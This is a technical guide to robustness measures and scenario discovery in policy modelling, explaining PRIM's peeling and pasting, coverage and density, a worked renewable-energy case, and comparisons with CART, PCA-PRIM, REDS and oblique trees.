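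The parties should agree on the threshold before they see the results, because afterwards everyone will know which threshold favours which plan. The analysts can then relabel the same runs with a slightly higher and a slightly lower threshold, without running the model again. If a plan looks robust at 5 million cubic metres and fragile at 4 million, the parties need to know that before they choose it.

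### What comparisons of the measures have found

Several research teams have applied different measures to the same real or realistic problem to see whether the choice matters in practice. *How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?* (Herman, Reed and colleagues, 2015) studied water utilities in the Research Triangle region of North Carolina and found that choices of method, including the choice of measure, led to substantially different plans. According to McPhail and colleagues, the study compared two regret-based measures with two threshold-based ones, and the regret-based measures tended to agree with each other.

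The utilities in that case had asked for reliability above 99 percent, restrictions on water use in fewer than 20 percent of years, and a worst-case cost below 5 percent (Reed and Herman, 2016, *Problem framing challenges for water systems planning under change*). Of the measures compared, only one, a threshold measure covering several requirements at once, selected a plan that met all three. This is partly to be expected, because that measure rewards plans for meeting requirements. The result is still a useful warning, because the other measures are in common use and each would have given the utilities a plan that fell short of their requirements.

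McPhail and colleagues made the broadest comparison. They applied ten measures to 72 plans for Adelaide's water supply, 19 policies for operating Lake Como in Italy, and 11 long-term plans for flood protection on a hypothetical Dutch river called the Waas. For each pair of measures, they calculated how often both put two plans in the same order. These are the results for three of the classical criteria, in percent:

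| Measures compared | Adelaide, water supply | Como, flooding | Como, irrigation | Waas, flood damage | Waas, casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin and minimax regret | 46 | 98 | 90 | 98 | 89 |
| Maximin and equal weights | 41 | 95 | 90 | 98 | 100 |
| Minimax regret and equal weights | 95 | 95 | 94 | 100 | 89 |

Most of these figures are high. The two low ones arise because many of the plans did not meet demand in a single year of Adelaide's worst future. Maximin uses only that future, so it ranked those plans as equal, while the other measures still separated them. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from maximin's ties rather than from opposite rankings. An agency can spot the problem by checking whether many plans share the same worst score.

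Measures that describe the shape of the results behaved very differently. One of them, which scores how sharply a plan's results cluster, agreed with maximin, minimax regret and equal weights on the order of only 8 to 11 percent of pairs of plans in Adelaide, which is close to a complete reversal. The comparison did not include the domain criterion, the measure that robust decision making uses most, so it does not show how often that criterion would agree with the others.

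Two members of the team, Giuliani and Castelletti, had earlier compared five classical criteria at Lake Como, where the operator has to store water for summer irrigation but keep the level low enough to prevent floods. They found that an analyst who misjudges the operator's attitude to risk will mispredict what the operator does and underestimate how well the system performs. In such a case, analysts have to find out which measure the person in charge uses and use the same one.

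Kwakkel, Eker and Pruyt (2016), in *How robust is a robust policy?*, compared the policies that five robustness measures identified for moving Europe's energy system towards sustainability. They advise analysts to use several measures, and found it especially informative to treat average performance and spread as two separate goals. Software such as Rapid Robustness' *rapid.robustness.analysis* package makes such checks easy, with functions that show how the ranking changes under a different measure or set of futures.

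### Whether the measure decides the answer

The obvious objection is that an agency can look for a measure that ranks its preferred plan first. In the example, a supporter of any of the three plans could cite a respectable criterion. Robust decision making was supposed to end arguments in which people choose the probabilities that suit them, and choosing a measure this way looks like the same problem.

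The method's developers reply that no criterion is best in all circumstances, and that the parties choose one together as part of framing the decision. They also deny that the score is meant to choose a strategy. "RDM does not determine the best strategy," Lempert and colleagues wrote in a passage that Mogensen and Thorstad quote. Lempert and colleagues say its purpose is to reduce a complicated problem to a few trade-offs for decision-makers to consider. An undated RAND paper, *Are Robustness Measures Robust?*, similarly criticises attempts to turn robustness into a number and optimise that number, though it defends robustness as a goal.

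This reply is only partly convincing. As Mogensen and Thorstad point out, any decision-support tool has to assume something about what makes a decision good, or its users would not know which information to emphasise. If the analysts show only futures with high regret, the parties will discuss regret. The choice of measure therefore influences the deliberation even when nobody uses the measure to rank the plans, and this influence is greatest when the analysts choose it alone.

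But the disagreement is now about whether the town should accept a small risk of disaster in return for better results most of the time, which is the kind of question voters elect councillors to decide. Two councillors who argue about the chance of a wet future are arguing about hydrology, which they may not understand. They can also see the trade-off: someone who prefers B to A gives up 4 points in each of the first three futures to gain 6 in the fourth.

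Often the parties will not need to choose among the five criteria. If one plan does better than another in every future, it will rank at least as high under all five. The criteria may also agree when neither plan is better in every future. In RAND's early study of carbon taxes and technology subsidies, combining the two was the robust choice under both minimax regret and the domain criterion.

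## Finding the conditions of failure with PRIM

After labelling every run a success or a failure, analysts have a table with one row per future, a column for each uncertain input and a final column recording the label as one or zero. If there are only two or three inputs, a few scatter plots may show where the failures lie. With nine inputs, there are 36 pairs to plot, and a failure that needs three conditions at once may not stand out in any single plot. Analysts therefore use an algorithm to search the table for a few conditions that most failures share and most successes do not.

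The Patient Rule Induction Method, or PRIM, remains the predominant algorithm for scenario discovery, according to *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery* (ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel, 2026). Friedman and Fisher (1999) presented it in *Bump hunting in high-dimensional data* as a general way to find regions of a dataset where some output is much higher than its overall average. In scenario discovery, the output is 1 for a case of interest (a future in which the strategy fails) and 0 for every other future, so the average output of a region is the share of its futures in which the strategy fails.

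PRIM describes each region as a box, which is a set of lower and upper limits on some of the inputs. "Rainfall down by more than 10 percent and demand up by more than 25 percent" is a box with two restricted inputs. The other inputs can take any value in their ranges.

### Peeling, pasting and covering

PRIM starts with everything and trims. The trimming stage, called peeling, goes as follows:

1. Start with a box that contains every future.
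2. For each numerical input, mark off the slice of futures with the lowest values and the slice with the highest. Each slice holds a fixed share, α, of the futures still in the box, usually 5 or 10 percent.
3. For each slice, work out the share of failures among the futures that would remain without it. This share is the density of the remaining box.
4. Remove the slice that leaves the highest density.
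5. Repeat from step 2 until another cut would leave too few futures, often 5 percent of the ensemble.

Suppose a flood defence plan has two uncertain inputs, sea-level rise and storm strength, and fails in 20 of 100 futures, a density of 0.2. With α at 10 percent, the first peel has four candidate slices of ten futures each, one at the low end and one at the high end of each input.

| Slice removed | Failures in the slice | Failures among the remaining 90 | Density of the remaining box |
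|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest sea-level rise | 0 | 20 | 0.222 |
| Weakest storms | 1 | 19 | 0.211 |
| Strongest storms | 3 | 17 | 0.189 |
| Highest sea-level rise | 5 | 15 | 0.167 |

PRIM removes the ten futures with the lowest sea-level rise. If the sea rises by less than 20 centimetres in all ten and by more in the rest, the box's first condition is a rise of at least 20 centimetres.

In the next round the slices hold 9 futures each, and PRIM recounts the failures because the previous cut removed some futures from the old slices. Suppose the best slice now contains one failure. Removing it leaves 19 failures in 81 futures, a density of 0.235. The density still rises because the slice's failure rate, one in nine, is lower than the box's, but the box has lost a failure for the first time. PRIM can tighten the limit on the same input again in later rounds.

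The method is "patient" because each cut is small. Going from the whole ensemble down to 5 percent of it takes about 58 rounds if each removes 5 percent of what is left, 28 if each removes 10 percent, and four if each removes half. Friedman and Fisher contrast this with the greedy strategy of most rule-finding methods, which take the largest immediate gain. When cuts are small, one unlucky cut does little damage, and later rounds can make up for it by trimming other inputs. But PRIM still takes the best available cut in each round, so it can miss a better box that would have required a worse cut at the start.

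Comparing slices by density alone is fair only if they are about the same size. Categorical inputs break this condition because PRIM has to remove a whole category at once. Suppose that the government builds a tidal barrier in 40 of the 100 futures, and the plan fails in 3 of those 40. Removing all 40 would leave 17 failures in 60 futures, a density of 0.283. That is higher than the density for any slice in the table, but it takes away 40 futures in one step.

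Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen (2016), in *Improving scenario discovery for handling heterogeneous uncertainties and multinomial classified outcomes*, recommend dividing the gain in density by the number of futures removed. The barrier category then scores 0.083/40, or 0.0021, and the slice with the lowest sea-level rise scores 0.022/10, or 0.0022, so PRIM makes the smaller cut. The *prim* module of the EMA Workbench, a free Python package that many analysts use for scenario discovery, applies this rule by default. The choice of rule hardly matters when all the inputs are numerical.

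Peeling can leave a limit tighter than necessary. PRIM may have cut away moderate storms early, when the box still contained many futures with little sea-level rise. Once those futures are gone, most of the remaining futures just outside the storm limit may be failures. In a second stage, called pasting, PRIM adds thin slices back as long as the density does not fall. If a box holds 32 failures in 40 futures (0.80), PRIM would add a slice of two failures, making 34 in 42 (0.81), but would reject a slice of one failure and one success, making 33 in 42 (0.79). Pasting is often a minor correction. Arzamasov and Böhm (2019) left it out of their main experiments in *Scenario Discovery via Rule Extraction* and found that this did not significantly affect the results.

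A plan can also fail for reasons unrelated to each other, in which case one box will not hold all the failures. In the third stage, covering, PRIM sets aside every future in the analyst's chosen box and repeats the search on the rest. The second box can restrict different inputs from the first. The analyst stops when the next box is too sparse or too complicated to be worth reporting.

### Three measures that conflict

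Density is one of three measures analysts use to judge a box. Let B be the set of futures in the box, I the set of all cases of interest in the ensemble, and |S| the number of members in any set S.

- Coverage = |B ∩ I| / |I|, the share of all the failures that lie inside the box.
- Density = |B ∩ I| / |B|, the share of the futures inside the box that are failures.
- Interpretability has no agreed formula. Bryant (2009), in *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms*, defines it only as something that decreases with the number of boxes and the number of restricted inputs.

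Coverage and density correspond to recall and precision in machine learning. A box with low coverage misses many failures, and a box with low density contains many cases that are not failures.

The box that contains every future has a coverage of 1 and a density equal to the overall failure rate. At first PRIM can often remove slices with no failures, which raises density without reducing coverage. Once no such slices remain, each further cut also removes some failures, so coverage falls. Density keeps rising as long as failures are rarer in the removed slice than in the rest of the box.

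The conflict can be sharp, as it is for Alder Valley, the invented water agency from the earlier sections. If the agency assumes that 80 percent of imports arrive in every future and counts only shortages above 10 million cubic metres as failures, the recycling plan fails when 80g − 60r is greater than 32, where g is the growth in demand and r the change in rainfall, both as fractions. This happens in about 21 percent of futures. Here are three boxes that the agency could use to describe those failures, with coverage and density calculated for an ensemble large enough to fill the ranges evenly.

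| Demand growth above | Rainfall change below | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.5% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| 25% | −10% | 78% | 88% |
| 28.75% | −15% | 50% | 100% |

On a plot of rainfall against demand, the failures fill a triangle, because the drier it gets, the less growth in demand it takes to cause a shortage. A box has square corners, so it must include some successes, leave out some failures, or both.

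The best box depends on how the agency will use it. If staff will use it as a warning to start a cheap study of new wells, false alarms cost little and the widest box is safest. If the warning would commit the town to an expensive pipeline, the agency will want to be surer that a shortage is coming, so the narrowest box looks better. The middle box suits a public report, which has to describe most of the failures without too many exceptions.

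Interpretability conflicts with both density and coverage. Limiting one more input usually raises density, and adding a second box usually raises coverage, but each makes the description longer. Most analysts measure interpretability by counting the restricted inputs, which is a rough guide. The online methods guide Uncertain Futures points out that some limits are easier to interpret than others. A councillor will understand three limits on rainfall, demand and imports sooner than a single limit on a statistical parameter of the river model.

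Bryant says that no all-purpose formula can combine the three measures into one score, and describes PRIM as interactive by design. PRIM keeps every box it produces while peeling. The analyst then plots the boxes' coverage against their density and picks one. Two competent analysts may pick different boxes from the same plot, so an agency that receives a scenario should also ask for the plot.

Readers of a PRIM analysis should also check whether the analyst chose the box, because some software selects the last one by default. That box has the highest density and usually the lowest coverage. TMIP-EMAT's *PRIM*, a guide for transport modellers, gives an example from 5,000 runs of a road-building model. The default box had a density of almost 1 but a coverage of 0.21, and it restricted six inputs. An earlier box on the same path had a density of 0.71 and a coverage of 0.73, and it restricted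 only three inputs.

### A worked case: the cost of a renewable energy requirement

Bryant and Lempert demonstrated scenario discovery with PRIM in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2010). Their subject was a proposal that the United States should get 25 percent of its electricity and motor fuel from renewable sources by 2025, and they wanted to know under what conditions this would cost an unacceptable amount. As Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen describe the study, it used an existing simulation model and varied nine inputs in a Latin hypercube sample:

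| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Supply of low-cost biomass | 450 to 1,000 million tons |
| Biomass backstop price | $90 to $200 per ton |
| Elasticity of transport demand | −0.8 to −0.2 |
| Biofuel production cost | $67 to $134 per unit |
| Biofuel yield | 80 to 100 gallons per ton |
| Electricity produced alongside biofuel | 0 to 2 kilowatt-hours per gallon |
| Distribution of feedstock supply | 0 to 1 |
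| Elasticity of oil supply | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Shift in the oil supply curve | −10 to 10 percent |

Biomass here means crops, wood and plant waste used to make fuel or electricity. The backstop price is the cost of additional biomass once the cheap supply runs out. Elasticity measures how strongly demand responds to price. A 10 percent rise in price cuts demand by about 8 percent at an elasticity of −0.8, and by about 2 percent at −0.2.

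The requirement was too expensive in 89 of the dataset's 882 futures, or about 10 percent. Bryant shared the data, so other people can repeat the search. The EMA Workbench tutorial *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* does so with the original slice size of 10 percent. Its limits differ slightly from the published ones because the two programs score slices and break ties differently, but the conclusions are the same.

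PRIM peeled until it had a box of 45 futures, all of them failures, so its density was 1.0. Its coverage was only 0.51, because the other 44 failures lay outside the box, and describing the box required limits on six inputs. A planner with this box would know about one group of conditions that was always too expensive in the simulations, but would not know which conditions led to almost half the failures.

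The tutorial follows Bryant and Lempert and goes back along the path to box 21. This box contains 87 futures, 67 of which are failures, so its density is 67/87, or 0.77, and its coverage is 67/89, or 0.75. Compared with the last box, it contains 22 more failures and 20 successes, and has two fewer conditions. The four restricted inputs are the supply of low-cost biomass, the backstop price, the elasticity of transport demand, and the biofuel production cost, which the data file labels "cellulosic cost".

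### Checking the box

A limit in a box may reflect chance, because PRIM makes its later cuts on very little evidence, as a formula from Arzamasov and Böhm shows. If each peel removes a share α of the remaining futures, then after j peels of an ensemble of N futures, the next slice holds about n = α(1 − α)ʲN futures. With 882 futures and slices of 10 percent, the first slice holds 88 futures, but after 20 peels a slice holds only 11. If the true share of failures in that part of the input space is μ, the observed share has a variance of μ(1 − μ)/n. For a true share of 30 percent and 11 futures, the standard deviation is about 14 percentage points.

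PRIM also picks the best of up to 18 such slices in every round, two for each of the nine inputs, and the slice it picks is often best by chance. It can therefore set a limit on an input that has no effect on cost. Bryant's software and the EMA Workbench both provide two checks for this.

**Resampling** tests whether PRIM restricts the same inputs when it is run on different subsets of the futures. The workbench draws a random half of the futures and runs PRIM on it, repeating this ten times. In each run it finds the box closest to the original in coverage and the box closest in density, and records which inputs they restrict. For box 21, both ways of matching gave the same counts, which clearly separated the inputs. Biomass supply, backstop price and demand elasticity appeared in all ten runs and production cost in nine. Biofuel yield and electricity output appeared in two, and the remaining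 three inputs in none.

Resampling does not always give such clear results. Kwakkel's (2018) *A generalized many-objective optimization approach for scenario discovery* presents a resampling table for the same nine inputs as evidence that PRIM tends to overfit, that is, to describe accidents of the sample. All nine appeared in at least half of the runs when he matched on coverage, and in at least 80 percent when he matched on density. The two tables may well concern different boxes, since a tighter box tends to restrict more inputs. A table like Kwakkel's gives no grounds for saying that one input matters and another does not, which is a reason to go back along the path to a larger box.

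**The quasi-p-value** tests whether each restriction adds anything to the others. The analyst removes one restriction, keeps the rest, and notes the density d of the larger box that results. The original box holds T futures, H of which are failures. If the restriction did nothing, each of those T futures would have a chance d of being a failure, and the quasi-p-value is the chance of seeing H failures or more:

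q = Σ C(T, k) dᵏ(1 − d)ᵀ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = H to k = T,

where C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k futures out of T. This is a one-sided binomial test, the same calculation that tells a gambler whether a coin has come up heads suspiciously often. A small value means that chance alone would rarely produce so many failures, so the restriction is probably useful.

For the production cost, the calculation goes like this. Without the limit on cost, the box would hold 95 futures and 68 failures, so d is 68/95, or 0.716. If the limit made no difference, the 87 futures of box 21 would contain about 62 failures on average. They contain 67, and the chance of 67 or more is 0.157. By the usual standard of 0.05, that is not significant. The other three restrictions pass easily:

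| Input | Limit in box 21 | Resampling runs that restricted it | Quasi-p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply of low-cost biomass | At most 756 million tons | 10 of 10 | 0.000005 |
| Biomass backstop price | At least $150 per ton | 10 of 10 | Less than 0.000000001 |
| Elasticity of transport demand | Between −0.42 and −0.20 | 10 of 10 | Less than 0.000000001 |
| Biofuel production cost | At least $72.65 per unit | 9 of 10 | 0.157 |

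The documentation of sdtoolkit, Bryant's software, warns that the test behind these quasi-p-values rests on assumptions that are "likely not actually met". A binomial test assumes that the hypothesis was fixed before independent data were collected, but PRIM searched the same futures that the test uses and chose the limits because they raised the density. Very small values are therefore weaker evidence than they look. A large value is more useful, because it means that a restriction adds little even though the search selected it for raising the density.

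### Dropping a condition

The tutorial drops the limit on production cost because it is not significant, which leaves three conditions. The box then holds 95 futures, 68 of them failures, so coverage rises slightly to 0.76 and density falls to 0.72.

| Box | Futures | Failures | Coverage | Density | Restricted inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole ensemble | 882 | 89 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0 |
| End of peeling | 45 | 45 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 6 |
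| Box 21 | 87 | 67 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 4 |
| Box 21 without production cost | 95 | 68 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 3 |

Dropping the limit on production cost was reasonable, though the two checks disagree about it. The limit failed the binomial test but appeared in nine of the ten resampling runs. It excludes 8 futures, only 1 of which is a failure, whereas about seven in ten of the futures in the larger box are failures. A random draw of 8 futures from the 95 would contain so few failures only about once in 2,000 tries. That figure overstates the evidence for the limit, because PRIM searched for a slice with few failures, but it does suggest that very low production costs make the requirement cheaper. The binomial test misses this effect because it compares totals for all 87 remaining futures, and removing 8 hardly changes those totals.

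The better reason to drop the limit is that it excludes only production costs between $67 and $72.65, the lowest 8 percent of the range. A fourth condition, that biofuel must not be extremely cheap to produce, would lengthen the description and give a planner almost no useful information. An analyst who finds a restriction like this should consider how much of the range it removes as well as its score. If the limit had excluded half the range, a value of 0.157 would have been weaker grounds for dropping it, especially since it appeared in nine of ten runs.

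### Looking for a second box

The final box leaves 21 failures unexplained among the 787 futures outside it. The tutorial sets aside the 95 futures in the box and runs PRIM again on the rest. The best result scores 0.354, far below the required 0.8, so the program returns no second box.

The tutorial calls the figure of 0.354 coverage, but it must be density. No whole number of failures out of 21 gives that figure, whereas 17 failures in a box of 48 futures does, and the workbench's documentation defines the threshold as a minimum density. Reading the figure as coverage makes the rejected box look worse than it was. The box held 17 of the 21 remaining failures, and failures were about 13 times as common in it as in the futures it came from.

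An analyst mainly worried about missing failures might have kept this second box. Together, the two boxes would hold 85 of the 89 failures, a coverage of 0.96, but their combined density would be only 85/143, or 0.59, and almost two-thirds of the futures in the second box would be false alarms. Second boxes also tend to be complicated. The one in the TMIP-EMAT road example restricted eight inputs, too many to hold most decision-makers' attention, and added only 12 percentage points of coverage, at a density of 0.43.

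The leftover failures may have the same cause as those in the first box. If the true boundary between success and failure is slanted, as in Alder Valley, some failures will lie just outside any box. For instance, a future with slightly more cheap biomass than the limit may still be too expensive if the backstop price is very high. Plotting the leftover failures against the first box's limits quickly shows whether they cluster along its edges.

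### Putting the box into words

The final box has three conditions: a supply of low-cost biomass of at most 756 million tons, a backstop price of at least $150 per ton, and an elasticity of transport demand between −0.42 and −0.20. A planner could use it in this form:

In the simulations, the 25 percent requirement was usually too expensive when there was less than about 756 million tons of cheap biomass, further biomass cost more than $150 a ton, and a 10 percent rise in price cut transport demand by no more than about 4 percent.

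A second sentence should give the counts. The requirement was too expensive in 68 of the 95 futures that met all three conditions (72 percent) and in 21 of the 787 that did not (3 percent). Most readers will understand these percentages faster than a coverage and a density. The percentages are shares of the sample and do not give the odds of a cost overrun.

The wording has to match the measures. A density of 0.72 supports "usually" but not "always", and a coverage of 0.76 rules out "only when", because about a quarter of the failures happened under other conditions. If the writer rounds the limits, for example to 750 million tons, someone should recount the futures, since moving an edge can change both measures.

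The conditions should also make sense to people who know the subject, and these do. If drivers hardly cut back when fuel gets more expensive, the country burns more fuel, and supplying a quarter of that larger total takes more biofuel. If cheap biomass is scarce, producers have to make the extra biofuel from expensive biomass. If an expert could not explain a box this way, they would have good reason to suspect the sample or the model.

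## Choosing an algorithm and recognising a misleading box

PRIM's main rival is Classification and Regression Trees (CART), an algorithm from 1984 that statisticians use for many kinds of prediction. PRIM trims slices off one box and discards them. CART keeps every future and cuts the whole input space into pieces, as follows:

1. For each input, consider a cut halfway between every two neighbouring values.
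2. Make the cut that leaves the two sides purest, meaning closest to all failures or all successes.
3. Repeat the search separately on each side.
4. Stop when any further cut would leave a piece with fewer futures than a set minimum.

The usual measure is Gini impurity, which for two outcomes equals 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of failures. It is 0 when every future in a piece has the same label and 0.5 when half are failures.

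In Bryant and Lempert's data on the renewable energy requirement, 89 of the 882 futures were too expensive, so the impurity starts at 0.181. The EMA Workbench tutorial runs CART on these data, and its first cut is at an elasticity of transport demand of −0.439. The cut separates 528 futures, one of which was too expensive, from 354 futures, 88 of which were. This lowers the average impurity, weighted by the number of futures on each side, to 0.152. The finished tree has eight pieces, or leaves. Each leaf is a box, so its coverage and density can be calculated in the same way as for PRIM's boxes.

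| Leaf | Demand elasticity | Biomass backstop price | Futures | Failures | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best leaf | −0.32 to −0.20 | Above $148 | 84 | 54 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Second | −0.44 to −0.32 | Above $171 | 46 | 20 | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| Third (biofuel yield also below 89 gallons per ton) | −0.32 to −0.20 | Below $148 | 44 | 10 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Fourth | −0.44 to −0.32 | $144 to $171 | 44 | 4 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
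| Other four together | Various | Various | 664 | 1 | 0.01 | Under 0.01 |

PRIM's three-condition box did better than the best leaf on both measures, with a coverage of 0.76 and a density of 0.72. Its extra condition was a low supply of cheap biomass. CART's tree never uses that input because each leaf had to hold at least 5 percent of the ensemble, or 44 futures, and the best leaf's 84 futures are too few to split into two leaves of that size. PRIM can remove as few as eight futures at a time because the removed futures don't have to form a box of their own.

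Lowering the minimum lets CART make more cuts, but the description gets longer. In *Thinking Outside the Box*, Ter Horst (2025) ran CART on an artificial failure region shaped like a tilted rectangle. With a 5 percent minimum, the tree had 15 leaves. The three labelled as failures had a joint coverage of 0.63 and density of 0.89. With a 1 percent minimum, coverage rose to 0.80 and density to 0.92, but the boxes were more numerous and narrower.

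The tree is still useful as a second check because its two best leaves show a stepped boundary that PRIM's single box leaves out. If a 10 percent price rise cuts transport demand by less than about 3 percent, the requirement is usually too expensive once the backstop price passes $148. If demand falls by 3 to 4 percent, failures become common only once the backstop price passes $171. The price limit therefore depends on how strongly demand responds, and an algorithm that can only make square cuts represents a slanted boundary of this kind as steps.

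CART can also handle more than two kinds of outcome at once. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen tried it on 286 runs of a world economy model, sorted into six classes, and compared it with running PRIM once per class and with a version of PRIM that uses Gini impurity. CART produced 15 leaves, many with only about 16 runs. The Gini version of PRIM gave no clear explanation for one class that the other two methods described well. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen found that no method was best overall and suggest using all three together.

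### What the variants repair, and what they cost

*Improving scenario discovery using orthogonal rotations* (Dalal, Han and colleagues, 2013) handles slanted boundaries by rotating the axes. Its method, PCA-PRIM, uses principal component analysis to find the direction in which the failures are most spread out, then runs PRIM along that direction and the ones at right angles to it. According to ter Horst, this raised the F1 score (the harmonic mean of coverage and density) by 37 percent on artificial data and 16 percent on a policy model.

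In Alder Valley, rotating the axes would make the box denser but harder to interpret. With 80 percent of imports arriving, the recycling plan fails when 80g − 60r exceeds 32, where g is demand growth and r is the change in rainfall. An ordinary box that holds all the failures has a density of 50 percent, while a single limit on the rotated axis would hold them all at a density of about 77 percent. The density would not reach 100 percent because the method follows the spread of the failures, which tilts by about 30 degrees on an evenly scaled plot, while their edge tilts by about 37 degrees. The resulting condition is a limit on 0.87g − 0.50r, a quantity that councillors will not recognise.

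Sums and ratios that already mean something are often a simpler repair, and analysts should try them before they let an algorithm choose the weights. In Alder Valley, 80g is extra demand and −60r is local supply lost to drought, both in millions of cubic metres. Adding them makes a new input and reduces the box to one readable condition: the plan fails when extra demand plus lost supply exceeds 32 million cubic metres. The new box has 100 percent coverage and density.

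PCA-PRIM also applies a single rotation to the whole space, so it can't fit a ring-shaped or curved region, and it handles categorical inputs poorly. Only a few applied studies have used it. One, on the copper market, rotated inputs only within groups of related variables to keep the result readable.

**A changed objective for mixed inputs.** Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen recommend scoring each cut by the density gained per future removed. They tested this rule on 20,000 runs of a European energy model with 46 uncertain inputs, some numerical and some categorical. The original rule repeatedly removed whole categories, and its boxes had lower coverage and density. The change has no noticeable drawback, and ter Horst and colleagues say it is the only modification that analysts have widely adopted, because the most popular software made it the default.

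To keep PRIM from settling on an inferior box, *Improving scenario discovery by bagging random boxes* (Kwakkel and Cunningham, 2016) proposes running it many times on random samples of the futures and random subsets of the inputs, then keeping the boxes that no other box beats. Many-objective search replaces peeling with an optimiser that proposes whole boxes and scores each on coverage, density and the number of restricted inputs. Kwakkel found that its boxes were slightly better than PRIM's on all three measures but described essentially the same regions. It needs far more computing, though it lets the analyst impose further requirements, such as a significance test that every restriction must pass. For most agencies, the small improvement won't be worth the extra effort.

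When each simulation run takes hours, analysts may have time for only a few hundred. REDS (Rule Extraction for Discovering Scenarios) fits a machine-learning model, such as a random forest, to those runs. It then draws up to 100,000 new points, uses the fitted model instead of the simulation to label each one a success or a failure, and runs PRIM on the labelled points. This helps because PRIM's later cuts would otherwise be based on a dozen futures or fewer.

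In *REDS*, Arzamasov and Böhm (2021) tested the method on 33 problems with known answers, repeating each test 50 times and scoring the boxes on 20,000 new points. In the table, "tuned" means they chose PRIM's slice size by checking several sizes on held-out data. Overlap is the volume that boxes from two separate samples share, as a percentage of the volume they cover together.

| Average result for the last box | 200 runs | 400 runs | 800 runs |
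|---|---|---|---|
| Density, standard PRIM | 71.8% | 81.1% | 87.1% |
| Density, tuned PRIM | 78.1% | 85.9% | 90.5% |
| Density, REDS | 86.4% | 92.6% | 95.3% |
| Overlap, standard PRIM | 40.5% | 42.7% | 45.0% |
| Overlap, tuned PRIM | 45.2% | 47.3% | 49.0% |
| Overlap, REDS | 51.3% | 53.6% | 55.8% |
| Irrelevant inputs restricted, standard PRIM | 2.83 | 2.77 | 2.43 |
| Irrelevant inputs restricted, tuned PRIM | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
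| Irrelevant inputs restricted, REDS | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

REDS reached a higher density with 400 runs than tuned PRIM did with 800, and a higher overlap with 200, so it saved 50 to 75 percent of the runs, depending on the measure. The often-quoted average saving of 75 percent comes from the 2019 version of the paper by Arzamasov and Böhm. The gain was larger on problems with more inputs.

Most of these problems were mathematical formulas, and a policy model may be less regular. If the fitted model smooths over a sudden drop, the 100,000 labels will contain the same error. An analyst who uses REDS should therefore make some real runs inside the final box and count the failures. The table also shows that tuning the slice size removed most of the irrelevant inputs without any extra runs.

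### The 2026 benchmark

Researchers had tested most of these variants on problems of their own choosing, so the results were hard to compare. Ter Horst and colleagues built a common set of tests with eight artificial failure regions. Five have two inputs (a tilted rectangle, a barbell, a ring segment, a sine wave and a star) and three have three inputs (a barbell, a ring segment and a saddle). Because the true shape of each region is known, researchers can see exactly what an algorithm missed.

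Two additions make the tests harder. The first blurs the boundary by relabelling some successes just outside the region as failures, with a probability that falls exponentially with distance. The second adds as many as 27 or 28 inputs that have no effect, bringing the total to 30, to test whether an algorithm ignores them.

The alternative tested was an oblique decision tree, which cuts on a weighted sum of inputs instead of one input at a time, so it can cut at any angle. In theory, four such cuts would enclose the tilted rectangle exactly. Ter Horst had screened six oblique trees, and the best of them, HHCART(D), was then compared with PRIM and CART. That comparison used only two of the eight shapes, the tilted rectangle and the two-input barbell, with 10,000 points each, a moderately blurred boundary and no irrelevant inputs. The F1 scores below are calculated from the published coverage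 and density.

| Shape | Algorithm | Regions | Coverage | Density | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted rectangle | PRIM | 1 | 79% | 80% | 0.79 |
| Tilted rectangle | CART | 3 | 70% | 86% | 0.77 |
| Tilted rectangle | HHCART(D), four levels of cuts | 2 | 80% | 84% | 0.82 |
| Barbell | PRIM | 2 | 68% | 93% | 0.79 |
| Barbell | CART | 4 | 77% | 90% | 0.83 |
| Barbell | HHCART(D), four levels | 1 | 88% | 79% | 0.83 |
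| Barbell | HHCART(D), six levels | 3 | 83% | 83% | 0.83 |

Ter Horst and colleagues conclude that the oblique tree does not outperform the older methods and that PRIM remains the algorithm of choice. The tree scored slightly better than PRIM on both shapes, so their conclusion depends on PRIM's results being easier to read. The tree needed four weighted sums to describe the barbell as one region and seven to describe it as three. PRIM described it with two plain boxes around the ends, leaving out the bar that joins them.

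They give two reasons why the freedom to cut at any angle gained so little. The tree takes the best cut at each step, regardless of how the cuts will fit together, so it never found the four lines that would have solved the rectangle. It also tries only a few angles, based on the main direction in which the failures are spread and the main direction in which the successes are spread. As in Alder Valley, these directions need not match that of the edge.

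Two shapes with two inputs each are a narrow basis for a general conclusion, and the researchers picked PRIM's boxes by hand from the sequence it produced. But ter Horst's thesis also includes a realistic case, a model of the European Union's energy transition with many inputs. The oblique rules for that model were long weighted sums that, on inspection, amounted to limits on single inputs. An agency choosing today can reasonably start with PRIM, run CART as a check, and turn to REDS if its model is slow.

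### Signs that a box misleads

No choice of algorithm protects against every bad box. These are the common faults and how to spot them.

| Fault | Sign | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The failure region is slanted or curved | Missed failures crowd along the box's edges, or CART's leaves form a staircase | A meaningful sum or ratio of inputs |
| There are several separate regions | Density falls over the first cuts, or a plot shows an empty band inside the box | A separate search for each kind of failure |
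| There are too few failures | The restricted inputs change when PRIM runs on half the futures | More runs in and around the box |
| The box depends on the threshold | An input drops out when the threshold moves slightly | Reporting only the conditions that survive |
| Inputs are correlated | Two inputs take turns in the resampling check | Sampling their common cause |

PRIM can go wrong from the first cut when failures occur in separate regions. Suppose a plan fails in two opposite corners of a square plot, each covering 9 percent of it. The overall failure rate is 18 percent, but the rate in a thin slice along any of the four edges is 30 percent, so every possible first cut lowers the density of failures in the remaining box. PRIM will eventually cut away one corner and settle on the other, and an analyst who stops after one box will report only half of the failure region. In other layouts,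 PRIM can enclose two regions in the same box, along with the successes between them.

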